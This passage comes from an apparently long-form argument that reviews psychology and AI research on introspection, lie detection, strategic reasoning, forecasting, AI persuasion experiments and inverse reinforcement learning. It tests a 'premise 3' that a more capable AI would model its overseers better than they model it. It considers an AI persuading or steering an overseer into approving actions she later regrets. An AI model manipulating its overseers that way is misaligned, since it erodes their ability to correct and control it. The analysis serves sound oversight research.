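*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have misidentified what introspection was supposed to reveal in the stockings experiment. Malle's distinction between reasons and causal history suggests one way this could be so. A shopper who says that the knit looked finer may be accurately reporting the belief she acted on, without knowing that the position of the stockings gave her that belief. Her answer would then be honest and correct, but incomplete. It would still mislead anyone who used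 it to predict her choices, because she would probably have chosen a different pair if the interviewer had rearranged the stockings.

### Reasons for choices people never made

The stocking experiment shows that position influenced shoppers as a group, but it cannot show that any particular shopper's explanation was false. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to test individuals' explanations. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. In three of the 15 trials, he used a conjuring trick to hand them the other photograph instead.

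Participants noticed 46 of the 354 switches at the time, or 13%. The total was no more than 26% even when it included participants who said afterwards that they had noticed something. More time helped somewhat, but choosing between faces that looked less alike did not. Even participants who had unlimited time and chose between dissimilar faces noticed no more than 27% of the switches at the time.

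Most of the others explained a choice they had not made. For example, someone who had picked a blonde said they chose the woman for her dark hair. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as a smile when the face in front of them was solemn, so some trace of the real decision had survived. Raters who did not know which photographs the experimenter had switched compared these explanations with explanations of genuine choices and found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty. People did question their own motives more often after a switch, but only in 5% of those explanations.

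Johansson told the BPS Research Digest, a psychology news service, that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed the switch and were too polite to mention it. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* cites later work in which many people still missed such switches when researchers took account of attention, involvement in the task and social pressure. The Lund group also tried the trick on people tasting jam and smelling tea, who noticed no more than a third of the switches. Even when the experimenters replaced cinnamon-apple with bitter grapefruit, participants noticed no more than half.

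Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two strangers, a choice with no lasting consequences for the participants. The researchers do not doubt that people can form detailed intentions. Their experiment proves that people can invent reasons for choices they did not make, but not that they invent reasons for their real choices. Still, participants' explanations for the two kinds of choice were so alike that a listener could not have used confidence or detail to tell them apart.

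These results are a problem for any test that scores judges against a person's own account. The problem is smaller for Ickes's playback method, in which speakers report what was going through their minds, than for tests of motive, in which people must say what made them act. A judge who correctly guesses someone's answer may only share that person's theory of why people do such things. If psychologists had scored the outsiders in the job-application experiment against the readers' own accounts of why they liked the applicant, the outsiders would have looked like excellent judges of motive, with a correlation of .89, even though those accounts bore no resemblance to the measured influences.

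Researchers cannot give up on asking people why they made a choice. The Lund group's *Choice Blindness summary* (2011) calls these self-reports indispensable to the humanities and social sciences. The experimenters here could check the reports because they controlled a possible cause and could see whether changing it changed people's choices. Outside a laboratory, it is usually impossible to rerun a decision with one thing changed. The nearest substitute is to compare what a person does across many situations and treat the person's own explanation as one piece of evidence.

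### Concealed motives

People sometimes know their motives and hide them. Lies are easier to study than honest mistakes about one's own motives because the experimenter knows who lied. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo, 2006) combined decades of experiments on spotting lies. As Epley reports, people correctly distinguished truths from lies 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They recognised about 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies, because they tended to believe what they heard.

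Epley describes an experiment in which people watched videos of speakers who were either lying or telling the truth about whether they had HIV. The viewers expected to be right 70% of the time but were right only 52%. Learning more about the speaker made them more confident but no more accurate.

Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, explains the tendency to believe others with his truth-default theory. People normally take statements as honest without considering that they might be lies. They start to consider it when something prompts them, such as an obvious motive to lie, a clash with known facts or a warning from somebody else. Levine thinks this is sensible because most people tell the truth most of the time, and a few prolific liars account for a large share of the lies.

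This advantage does not show up in the standard experiment, where about half of the statements are usually lies. If only one statement in ten were a lie, and people still recognised 61% of truths and 47% of lies, they would be right about 60% of the time (0.9 × 61 + 0.1 × 47). Someone who believed everything would be right 90% of the time but would never catch a liar, so overall accuracy is a poor measure for anyone whose job is to catch liars.

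Levine attributes the poor results to how little information judges get. They typically see a stranger on video for a minute or so, know nothing about the circumstances and cannot ask questions, so they can only go by the speaker's manner. Some people seem honest whether or not they are lying, and others seem shifty even when they are telling the truth. Judges tend to agree about who looks honest, but their impressions have little to do with who is telling the truth.

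Judges are more accurate when they have better evidence. In *Overlooking the Obvious* (2013), Bond and colleagues told judges what each speaker stood to gain by lying or by telling the truth. Judges were right almost every time when they had only this information, and less accurate when they could also watch the speaker. The incentives in that experiment were unusually simple. Real incentives seldom predict lying so well, because many people who could gain from a lie still tell the truth.

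Knowing the circumstances also helps people detect lies. In *Content in Context Improves Deception Detection Accuracy* (2010), J. Pete Blair, Levine and Allison Shaw gave some judges background facts to check the speaker's claims against. For example, someone who knows that a quiz was extremely hard has reason to doubt a contestant who says he got every answer by himself. Judges given such facts did clearly better than those who heard the same statements without them.

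Interviewers who have evidence can detect lies better by questioning a suspect before revealing it. Maria Hartwig and colleagues tested this with Swedish police trainees in *Strategic Use of Evidence During Police Interviews* (2006). The trainees interviewed people who had or had not committed a staged theft. Half had learned to ask for a free account first, and then ask about the facts the evidence covered, before revealing what they knew. If the police have found a suspect's fingerprints on a briefcase, an innocent person will usually mention having touched it. A guilty person is more likely to leave this out, or to deny it and so contradict evidence he does not know exists. The trainees taught this method judged 85% of suspects correctly, compared with 56% for the others, who had the same evidence.

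People seem to catch lies in much the same way in ordinary life. Hee Sun Park, Levine and colleagues, in *How People Really Detect Lies* (2002), asked students to recall a lie they had uncovered and how they uncovered it. Most had relied on what other people told them, on physical evidence or on a confession, often well after the lie. Fewer than 2% had relied only on how the liar spoke or behaved at the time. The students could describe only lies they had discovered, so their answers do not show how many others they had believed.

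## How predictable people are, to each other and to machines

Forecasts of what people will do next are easier to score than judgments about whether they lied or why they acted, because researchers can compare forecasts with actual behaviour without relying on anyone's account of their own reasons. Economists have studied such forecasts using games in which players win by predicting each other.

### Guessing what others will guess

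In one of these games, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. A player who expects the others to choose at random expects an average of 50, so he picks 33.3. A player who expects everyone else to pick 33.3 picks 22.2. Further steps of the same reasoning give 14.8, then 9.9, and so on towards 0. Everyone picking 0 is the only set of choices where nobody can do better by switching. In any other set, two thirds of the average is below the highest number picked, so whoever picked that number would have had a better chance with a lower one.

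Level-k reasoning models this way of thinking. A level-0 player ignores the others and picks 50 on average. A level-k player assumes the others reason one step less, so a level-1 player picks 33.3 and a level-2 player picks 22.2.

In *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (Nagel, 1995), 67 people played in four groups for a prize of 20 Deutschmarks, about $13. Their first guesses averaged 36.7, so the best choice was about 25. Nobody chose 0. Almost half picked numbers close to the level-1 or level-2 choice, and no more than 10% picked numbers that matched a higher level. Another 10% picked numbers above 67, even though two thirds of the average can never be that high. About a quarter of the players picked a number from 20 to 25, and they would have beaten anyone who followed the logic to its end and picked 0.

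Each group played four rounds and saw everyone's numbers after each one. By the last round, the groups' median guesses had fallen from around 30 to between 3 and 10. The players got closer to the equilibrium by responding to results, without reasoning further ahead. When Nagel counted steps of reasoning from the previous round's average instead of from 50, two steps remained the most common. A simpler rule described most players better. Those who had guessed too high cut their next guess more sharply, and those who had guessed too low cut it less. About 73% of the changes fitted this rule.

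A level-k player makes the odd assumption that everybody else is exactly one level below him. *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004) relaxes this assumption. In its model, a player who reasons k steps knows the relative numbers of players at every lower step, but assumes that nobody else reasons as far as he does. The number of steps follows a Poisson distribution, in which the share of players at step k is the share at step k − 1 multiplied by the average number of steps and divided by k, so players who reason many steps are rare. In 24 sets of data from the guessing game, the median estimate of that average was 1.61 steps, and an average of 1.5 fits the results of many other games.

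With an average of 1.5, the two versions of the theory give these guesses:

| Steps of reasoning | Share of players | Guess if all others are one step behind | Guess if others are a mixture of lower steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 50 (on average) | 50 (on average) |
| 1 | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 5% | 9.9 | 22.8 |

The guesses in the last column level off at about 22, because even the deepest reasoner knows that many of the others have hardly thought about the game. The best choice against this population is also about 22. To win, a player needs to know how far the others have reasoned, and reasoning much further than they have doesn't help by itself.

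A two-step player in this model believes that 40% of the others choose at random and 60% reason one step, but 44% of players actually reason at least two steps. She loses little from this mistake in a crowd, where a few deep thinkers hardly change the average, but she can lose more against a single opponent.

In a game Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein published in 2012, two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. The obvious request is 20. Anyone who expects that should ask for 19, anyone who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on. A level-2 player, who reasons two steps down from 20, asks for 18 and expects to get 38 shekels because she thinks her opponent will ask for 19. If he is at level 3, he asks for 17 and gets 37, while she gets 18. She did think about what he would do,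 but she imagined a simpler opponent, and studying that imaginary opponent more carefully would not have helped her.

This is a small-scale version of the asymmetry in premise 3, that a far more capable system models its overseers better than they model it. But Camerer and colleagues built this asymmetry into their model rather than discovering it. They assumed that players overlook their equals and superiors, partly because other research shows that people overrate their own skill. A version in which players recognised others at their own step fitted five sets of data less well, which gives this assumption some support. Camerer and colleagues also assumed that players correctly judge how many others are at each step below them. The data are less helpful for testing this, because the older version, in which everyone wrongly thinks the others are all one step behind, fits about as well. So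 we can't learn from the guessing game how well deep reasoners understand shallow ones.

A level-2 guess also does not prove that the player could not have reasoned further. A player who works out that the answer "should" be 0, but doubts that the others will, has good reason to guess higher. The models are more secure as descriptions of behaviour than as measures of how far people can reason. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* (Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri, 2012) reports that these models often predict people's first responses to a game better than equilibrium theory does.

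### Forecasting what people will do

Players in these games know every option and its payoff. Outside a game, a forecaster has to work out what a situation will feel like to the people in it, and she can be badly wrong even with a full description of the situation.

In Stanley Milgram's experiment at Yale, a volunteer believed he was helping with research on memory. The experimenter told him to give another man an electric shock for every wrong answer, moving one switch higher each time, up to 450 volts. The shocks were fake, and the other man was an accomplice who pounded on the wall at 300 and 315 volts and then stopped responding. If the volunteer objected, the experimenter urged him on with up to four set phrases, the last of which was "You have no other choice, you must go on."

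In *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, Milgram (1963) described the procedure in detail to 14 Yale seniors majoring in psychology and asked how 100 Americans of various ages and occupations would behave. Their estimates of how many would give the maximum shock, 450 volts, ranged from 0 to 3 and averaged 1.2. In the experiment, 26 of the 40 men gave it, and none stopped before 300 volts. Psychiatrists who read the plan for a version of the experiment expected about one person in a thousand to give the maximum shock, but 62.5% did.

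The students agreed closely with one another, so asking more students would not have exposed the mistake. Their mistake was about people in general, and in the studies Epley described, general knowledge of this kind helped people predict their own reputations. Psychologists still argue over whether to call the volunteers' behavior "obedience", but the forecasts were wrong either way.

Milgram's experiment became famous partly because so few people expected the result, so it is a poor guide to how often forecasts fail. Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope ran a more representative test in *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018). Thousands of online workers spent ten minutes alternately pressing two keys under different incentives, such as payment by results or a donation to charity. The researchers showed 208 academics the results for three of the incentives and asked them to forecast the other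 15. The academics' average forecast was close to the actual results and more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasters. More senior or more cited academics were no more accurate than the rest. As a group, the academics were better than students and online workers at predicting how much people would do, but no better at ranking the incentives by how well they worked.

Averaging forecasts works when individual errors partly cancel out. It worked for the key-pressing task but would not have helped with Milgram's students, who all erred in the same direction. Someone who has only the forecasts cannot easily tell whether their errors cancel out.

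People also trust their forecasts about particular people too much. David Dunning and colleagues (1990) asked students to predict how another student would react in various situations, and to say how confident they were. Some made predictions about a person they had just met and interviewed, others about their roommate. Both groups overestimated their accuracy, according to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong. According to a textbook chapter in *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, this study and a companion one from the same year covered more than 10,000 judgements and found overconfidence of roughly 10 to 15%.

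Those judgements included people's predictions of their own behaviour, so poor access to someone else's mind cannot fully explain overconfidence. A student may know that she wants to work harder next term and still be wrong about whether she will.

### What machines can predict about people

The first machines to compete with human judges of character relied on records. In 2015, Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell used the Facebook pages that 86,220 people had "liked" to predict their answers to a personality questionnaire. The predictions correlated at .56 with people's descriptions of themselves, compared with .49 for descriptions by their friends. The predictions were more accurate than a colleague's judgement with ten likes, and more accurate than a spouse's with about 300.

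The method was an ordinary linear regression with no model of why people like things, which shows that a method can predict people without understanding them. The comparison also judged accuracy against people's descriptions of themselves, which counts against friends who see a person more accurately than that person does.

Language models have since made the same approach far more general. In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues introduced a model called Centaur in *Nature*. They built it by further training Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, on written records of 160 psychology experiments, in which some 60,000 people had made more than 10 million choices. Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than psychologists' specialised models in all but one of the experiments. It still predicted choices well when the researchers changed the story around a task, such as by replacing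 spaceships with flying carpets.

Critics accept that Centaur predicts well but deny that it works like a human mind. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could recall 256 digits, while people manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding removed or contradicted the instructions for some tasks and reported that Centaur often still gave the answers people had given under the original instructions, whereas a person told to do something different would have done it. If Centaur relies on regularities in the old answers, its forecasts could fail in a new situation that resembles an old one only on the surface, and nothing in its past record would warn of this.

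Other researchers have asked language models to forecast the results of whole experiments. Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 the materials from 70 American survey experiments with 476 measured effects, and had it answer as different kinds of participants would. Its predictions correlated at .85 with the real effects. The correlation was .90 for experiments that had not been published when GPT-4's training data ended, so its accuracy did not simply come from memorized results. It did at least as well as human forecasters.

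A correlation shows that effects predicted to be larger tended to be larger, but the predicted sizes could still be wrong. More important for oversight, these forecasts are of a group's average response, which is also what people predicted best in DellaVigna and Pope's study. Premise 3, however, requires a system that can work out what a particular overseer believes and wants, and use that knowledge.

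### Persuading experts' audiences

Persuasion looks like a better test, because a persuader has to act on one person at a time. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked people in Britain to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. Participants then discussed the policy by text with a persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. The persuader was either a person or an AI model, and the researchers did not tell participants which. As a baseline, some participants chatted about a non-political topic instead.

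The researchers recruited three groups of skilled human persuaders. They ran a tournament among 1,154 online workers and invited roughly the top tenth. They also recruited professional canvassers from a fundraising firm and 56 debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition and four of whom were world champions. The debaters chose the issues for everyone, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

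| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers, not selected for skill | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with the AI that had beaten them. They could argue with it, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's opinion, and see what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by one point, which was too little to distinguish from chance. The AI's lead over the coached debaters comes from that study alone, while its other leads pool three studies. None of the 275 persuaders in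 the first two studies had an estimated effect larger than the AI's average.

The AI was also better than the canvassers at persuading people to donate money. In a final experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, for which the canvassers' firm had raised funds for seven years. Compared with the baseline, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by 21 pence.

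These effects mostly wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had become too small to detect. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation. This may be little comfort to an overseer, who could approve an action while briefly persuaded and regret it later.

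It is less clear how far the results apply to overseers. The participants were survey volunteers talking to strangers about matters in which they had little at stake, and they had no particular reason to be suspicious. An overseer knows she is dealing with an AI, but this may not help much, since earlier research found that labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. She can also check what the AI tells her, which should help more, because the participants were almost unable to notice false claims unaided. The share of false claims in a conversation correlated at only .05 with their sense that the other party had lied or made things up.

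### Whether persuasion requires a model of the listener

The AI's lead over the debaters seems to have come from its longer, faster replies rather than from reading its audience better. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

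The restriction cut the AI's factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the human and AI groups in the first two studies, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasiveness less well. This is a correlation across 13 groups, and slowing the AI also changed other things. For example, people felt less understood by it, but their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell almost twice as far.

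Hackenburg and colleagues cannot say why more claims work better. They suggest, among other explanations, that a longer list is more likely to include an argument that a particular listener will accept. If so, making many claims can substitute for knowing the listener. An AI that makes 37 claims can succeed even if most of them fail, so it doesn't have to choose them as carefully as a debater who only has time for a dozen.

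Giving an AI information about the person it is trying to persuade has helped surprisingly little. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 people and 19 language models. In some conversations the model had the person's initial opinion and reasons for it, and in others the researchers had trained it with further details such as age and party. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to the shift in opinion, and no method added more than one point. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence shifted opinion by 2.29 points more than just telling it to be persuasive. Instructions that rely on understanding the listener, such as framing the argument around the person's moral values, made the model less persuasive.

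Other experiments have found more evidence that personalisation helps. Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4 did better than human opponents in short online debates when it had basic personal data about the other side, but had no clear advantage without that data. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) calls the findings conflicting and suggests that results may differ because the experiments used personal information in different ways. The much larger experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the usual benefit is small, at least for the kinds of data they tried.

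The same 2025 experiments also contain the best evidence that some sort of model of the listener helps with persuasion. A conversation with GPT-4o shifted opinions 41% more than a 200-word message it had written. GPT-4o may have adapted to what people said, though a conversation also has room for more claims. Stronger evidence comes from a second model, which the researchers trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change someone's mind. At every turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.32 points for openly released models, but only 0.63 on average for the leading commercial models.

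A model that predicts how people will react to a reply does represent listeners, but mostly listeners in general. Cronbach's distinction between knowing people and knowing a person applies to such a model as much as it did to Dymond's students. Information about people in general improved persuasion, and adding information about the individual made only a small further difference.

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a game that a persuader can win only by working out what the target knows and wants. The persuader has to get the target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals, each of which affects three things the target may care about. For example, a proposal about AI might speed up development but reduce public trust. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target doesn't know four of them. Learning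 two of these would lead the target to choose the persuader's proposal, but learning all four would lead it to choose a different one, so the persuader must reveal those two and withhold the other two.

In the first experiment, the target was a computer program that responded only to relevant facts. It answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. When the persuaders could see what the target knew and valued, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did very well. When they could not, o3 did no better than chance, even though it could have found out by asking. People did moderately well in both cases.

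The researchers then replaced the program with people, who first played an assigned role and, in a later experiment, acted on their own opinions. This time o3 was the better persuader, and significantly better when it could see information about the target. Moore and colleagues infer that o3 persuaded people by other means, such as rhetoric, which had no effect on the program.

The model that failed was o3, from April 2025, and later models may well have learned to ask. But the experiment does establish that success at persuasion is not evidence of having modelled the person. For premise 3, this means that the persuasion results cannot show that AI systems model individuals better than people do, but also that an AI that can change an overseer's mind without modelling her doesn't need that advantage.

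### Limits on predicting people

Better records and larger models may not remove the uncertainty about individuals. Matthew Salganik and colleagues (2020) organised the Fragile Families Challenge to find out how predictable people's lives are. They gave 160 teams data with almost 13,000 variables on more than 4,000 American families, whom researchers had followed since the birth of a child. The teams had to predict six outcomes when the child was about fifteen, such as school grades or whether the family had been evicted.

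Even the best entries explained only about 20% of the variation in grades and in material hardship, and about 5% in each of the other four outcomes. They barely improved on a simple model with four variables chosen by an expert. Different methods also tended to make errors about the same families, which suggests that the errors came from the limits of the data rather than the choice of technique. A system with access to someone's daily messages would have better information than these teams did, so the results are not an upper limit on how accurate prediction can be. But they do show that it can be hard to predict what will happen to a person even with a very large amount of data about them.

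A more fundamental argument, from chaos theory, is that some predictions are impossible however intelligent the forecaster. Heninger (2023), writing for the research group AI Impacts, illustrated it with a pinball bouncing between three round disks on a table with no friction or slope. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between any two is at least 5 cm.

Suppose that two balls approach a disk on parallel paths, a tiny distance d apart. Because the disk is curved, the directions its surface faces at the two points they hit differ by an angle of at least d/R. The bounce doubles this angle, so the balls' paths then diverge by at least 2d/R. After crossing the gap to the next disk, the balls are at least 2dL/R apart. With these measurements, that is five times the original distance, and each further bounce multiplies the distance by at least five.

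Suppose the uncertainty about where a single ball starts is as small as an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres. After 12 bounces, the uncertainty has grown by a factor of 5¹², about 244 million, to 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball that should hit the next disk in the centre might miss it. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from determining the ball's position and speed much more precisely than this. Up to that limit, measuring the position five times more accurately would let a forecaster predict only one more bounce.

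Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, think that something similar probably makes important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable. If so, it would be harder for a superintelligence to manipulate people, at least precisely and over a long period. They acknowledge gaps in the argument. Single neurons and small networks can behave chaotically, but the same cells can also behave regularly, and nobody knows whether the brain as a whole amplifies atomic uncertainties enough to affect what a person does.

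Chaos in human behavior would rule out less prediction than it seems to. In simple chaotic systems, the overall statistics remain predictable when individual events do not, though Heninger and Johnson point out that this fails in more complicated ones. The persuaders in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments needed only the statistics to move opinion by several points on average, without forecasting what a given listener would say next.

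Skilled pinball players get round the limit in another way. Heninger notes that they catch the ball on a flipper and aim it up a ramp, where its path is predictable, and try to keep it away from the less predictable parts of the table. A manipulator could likewise steer people into situations where most of them behave alike. Milgram's experimenter did not know which volunteers would go on to 450 volts, but the situation and four set phrases led 26 of the 40 men to do so.

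Premise 3's claim that a more capable system would model its overseers better than they model it is therefore plausible but not yet well supported. There is good evidence that AI can predict people's average responses, but the evidence for predicting individuals is weak, and people did better than AI in the most direct test of reading an individual's hidden beliefs. None of these experiments measured how well people could predict the AI, so they can't establish an asymmetry. The stronger argument for premise 3 may be the effect of practice. Nagel's players made better guesses with practice even though they reasoned no further ahead. A system that sees thousands of its overseers' decisions can learn what they approve in the same way, while the overseers learn only from the mistakes they notice.

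## Why behaviour alone does not reveal a motive

Learning what people approve of from a record of their decisions is a standard problem in machine learning, called inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which assigns a value to each outcome or action, and the system looks for behaviour that earns the most reward. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system is given the behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it.

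Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, saw two uses for inferring a reward function from behaviour. It might help explain how people and animals behave, and it might let a machine learn an expert's skill. A reward function is often a much shorter description of a skill than a list of what to do in every situation, and it can still guide the machine in situations the expert never faced. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), engineers have inferred a reward function from expert drivers and used it successfully to guide self-driving cars in unfamiliar surroundings.

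Many reward functions fit the same behaviour. One that gives 0 for everything fits any behaviour, because nothing the agent could have done would have been better. Ng and Russell suggested picking a reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by a wide margin. This rule is sensible, but it is the researcher's choice and does not follow from the behaviour. They also assumed that the agent acts optimally, which people often don't.

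### Working back from an act to a goal

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that people solve a similar problem when they watch each other. In their model, an observer assumes that others plan more or less rationally and uses Bayes' rule to infer what someone wanted from what they did. The observer multiplies the probability of each goal before the act by the probability that someone with that goal would act this way, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

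In an invented example, Priya leaves a station for either the café or the library. A long fence stands in the way, and she goes round it instead of through a gate. An observer knows how long each route takes and at first thinks the two destinations equally likely.

Baker and colleagues assume that people usually, but not always, choose the option with the lowest cost, which here is travel time in minutes. The probability that Priya takes a route is proportional to e^(−β × cost), where β measures how reliably she picks the best one. If β is 0.5, she is 2.7 times as likely to take a route that saves two minutes as the slower one, and 7.4 times as likely if it saves four.

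| | Café | Library |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes if she goes round the fence | 10 | 14 |
| Minutes if she goes through the gate | 12 | 10 |
| Probability that she goes round, given this destination | 73% | 12% |
| Probability of this destination before she sets off | 50% | 50% |
| Probability of this destination after she goes round | 86% | 14% |

The 86% comes from dividing 0.73 × 0.5 by the sum of 0.73 × 0.5 and 0.12 × 0.5. It depends on the starting probabilities and on β, neither of which the observer learned from the walk. If Priya goes to the library four days out of five, the café's probability is only 61%. If she is absent-minded and her β is 0.1, it is 58% even with equal starting probabilities.

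To test the account, Baker and colleagues showed 16 people animations of a dot moving through a maze towards one of three marked goals. The animation paused partway, and people rated how likely each goal was. A version of the inverse-planning model in which the dot's goal could change on the way correlated at .97 with people's average ratings, compared with .82 for a version in which the goal was fixed. But a rule of thumb based only on the dot's latest move did nearly as well, at .96. It failed mainly when the latest move fitted two goals equally well but an earlier detour favoured one of them. People's ratings reflected the detour, as did the inverse-planning model's predictions.

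These figures measure how well the model predicts people's inferences, not how often those inferences are right. The researchers also gave participants a lot of help by telling them that the dots were intelligent aliens, that each alien was heading for a goal, and that the aliens could not walk through walls.

In a second experiment, people looked back over a longer path and judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point. The instructions added that scientists were not sure how the aliens decided where to go. The ratings best fitted a lower β, as if people thought the aliens were more erratic than before. Baker and colleagues suggest that the instructions may have caused this, though the task was also harder. If the instructions were the cause, people draw weaker conclusions about an agent's goal when they know less about how it plans.

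The model also fits people's inferences less well when the problem is complicated. *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations* (2018) attributes this to observers being unable to fully recognise that a complicated plan is rational. An overseer of a far more capable system could often have the same difficulty, and might take an efficient plan for an error or for the pursuit of some other goal.

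### Any motive fits any behaviour

Now suppose Priya picks the slower route as reliably as other people pick the quicker one, so her β is −0.5. Going round the fence then makes the library 77% likely. The observer draws the opposite conclusion from the same walk because an assumption about how she plans has changed.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved that this problem is completely general. In their terms, a policy is what a person would do in every situation, and a reward function represents the person's motive. A planner is whatever turns the reward function into the policy, including all the person's biases and mistakes. To find the motive, an observer must therefore split the policy into a planner and a reward function.

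Their theorem is that, for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function. The proof is to define a planner that produces the chosen policy whatever reward function it receives. For example, if Priya would go round the fence whatever she wanted, then seeing her do so doesn't reveal what she wants.

Some uncertainty about reward functions is harmless, since doubling every reward doesn't change which action is best. More observation can remove other kinds of uncertainty. A driver who takes the motorway may like speed or dislike traffic lights, and his choice on a day when the motorway is slow would help to show which. But Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the entire policy and can predict every action, so watching for longer would add no information.

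They describe three ways to split any policy that are useless as explanations but fit perfectly:

- An indifferent planner follows the policy whatever the rewards are, and the reward is 0 for everything.
- A greedy planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for doing what the policy does and 0 for anything else.
- An anti-greedy planner takes whichever action has the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for doing what the policy does and 0 for anything else.

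So the same behaviour could come from a person who wants nothing, who wants to do exactly what she does, or who wants to do anything except what she does and fails every time. A machine that tried to serve her preferences without knowing which was true could do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result to show that, whatever the machine does, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the best possible result by at least half the largest shortfall possible under any reward function.

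### Why the simplest explanation does not help

Preferring simpler explanations does not rule out these three, even though they seem contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Anything that explains a policy must contain enough information to generate it, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. The three contrived explanations add only a few instructions to that program, such as "ignore the rewards and do this", so they are about as simple as an explanation can be.

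Preferring the simplest explanation also fails to separate a motive from its opposite. If an explanation fits someone's behaviour, so does one in which every reward is reversed and the planner pursues the opposite of its rewards. Written as programs, the two explanations are almost equally simple, because they differ by only a couple of minus signs.

Armstrong and Mindermann then argue that the explanation people would accept is more complicated than the contrived ones, because it has to specify which of a person's actions are mistakes and how large those mistakes are. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of a buyer would have to specify how much of what she would pay for a bottle of wine came from that number and how much from her taste, and do the same for every other bias. People also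 disagree about what is rational, and sometimes change their minds after hearing an argument. On this argument, judgements about what is rational add information that the policy does not contain.

This last step is a conjecture, and it is weaker than the rest of the argument. Human behaviour is extremely complicated, and the shortest program that reproduces it might work by representing people's real goals and biases. In that case, the sensible explanation would be no more complicated than the contrived ones, but it would still have a reversed version of almost the same length.

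Another objection is that the argument would also rule out physics. Scientists successfully prefer simple theories, even though a law stating that whatever happened was going to happen would also "explain" the universe. But physicists test their theories mainly by predicting events. All the explanations that fit a complete policy predict the same actions, so choosing between them matters only when somebody needs to know which part of the explanation is the motive.

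Armstrong and Mindermann concede that simplicity depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the single symbol 0 and every other explanation is enormously long. For any two languages, translating from one to the other changes a program's length by no more than a fixed amount, but that amount can be arbitrarily large. They therefore limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which basic operations such as reversing a sign are short, and admit that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. Still, designing a language to favour the right explanation does little to solve the problem, since the designer would have to know that explanation first.

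They conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which motives are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Nobody can learn these from observation alone.

### A single hand of poker

Their own example is a hand of poker. Alice has a very strong hand that loses only if Bob holds the other two tens, which would give him four tens. This is unlikely, but he has been betting confidently. Alice could fold and give up the money, but she calls, so they compare hands.

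If Alice calls Bob's bet in a poker game, she may want to win the money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win. In that case she calls because she thinks from his manner that he has four tens, and she is pursuing her goal badly, since she will probably win. Or she may call every hand out of habit and want nothing in particular from this one.

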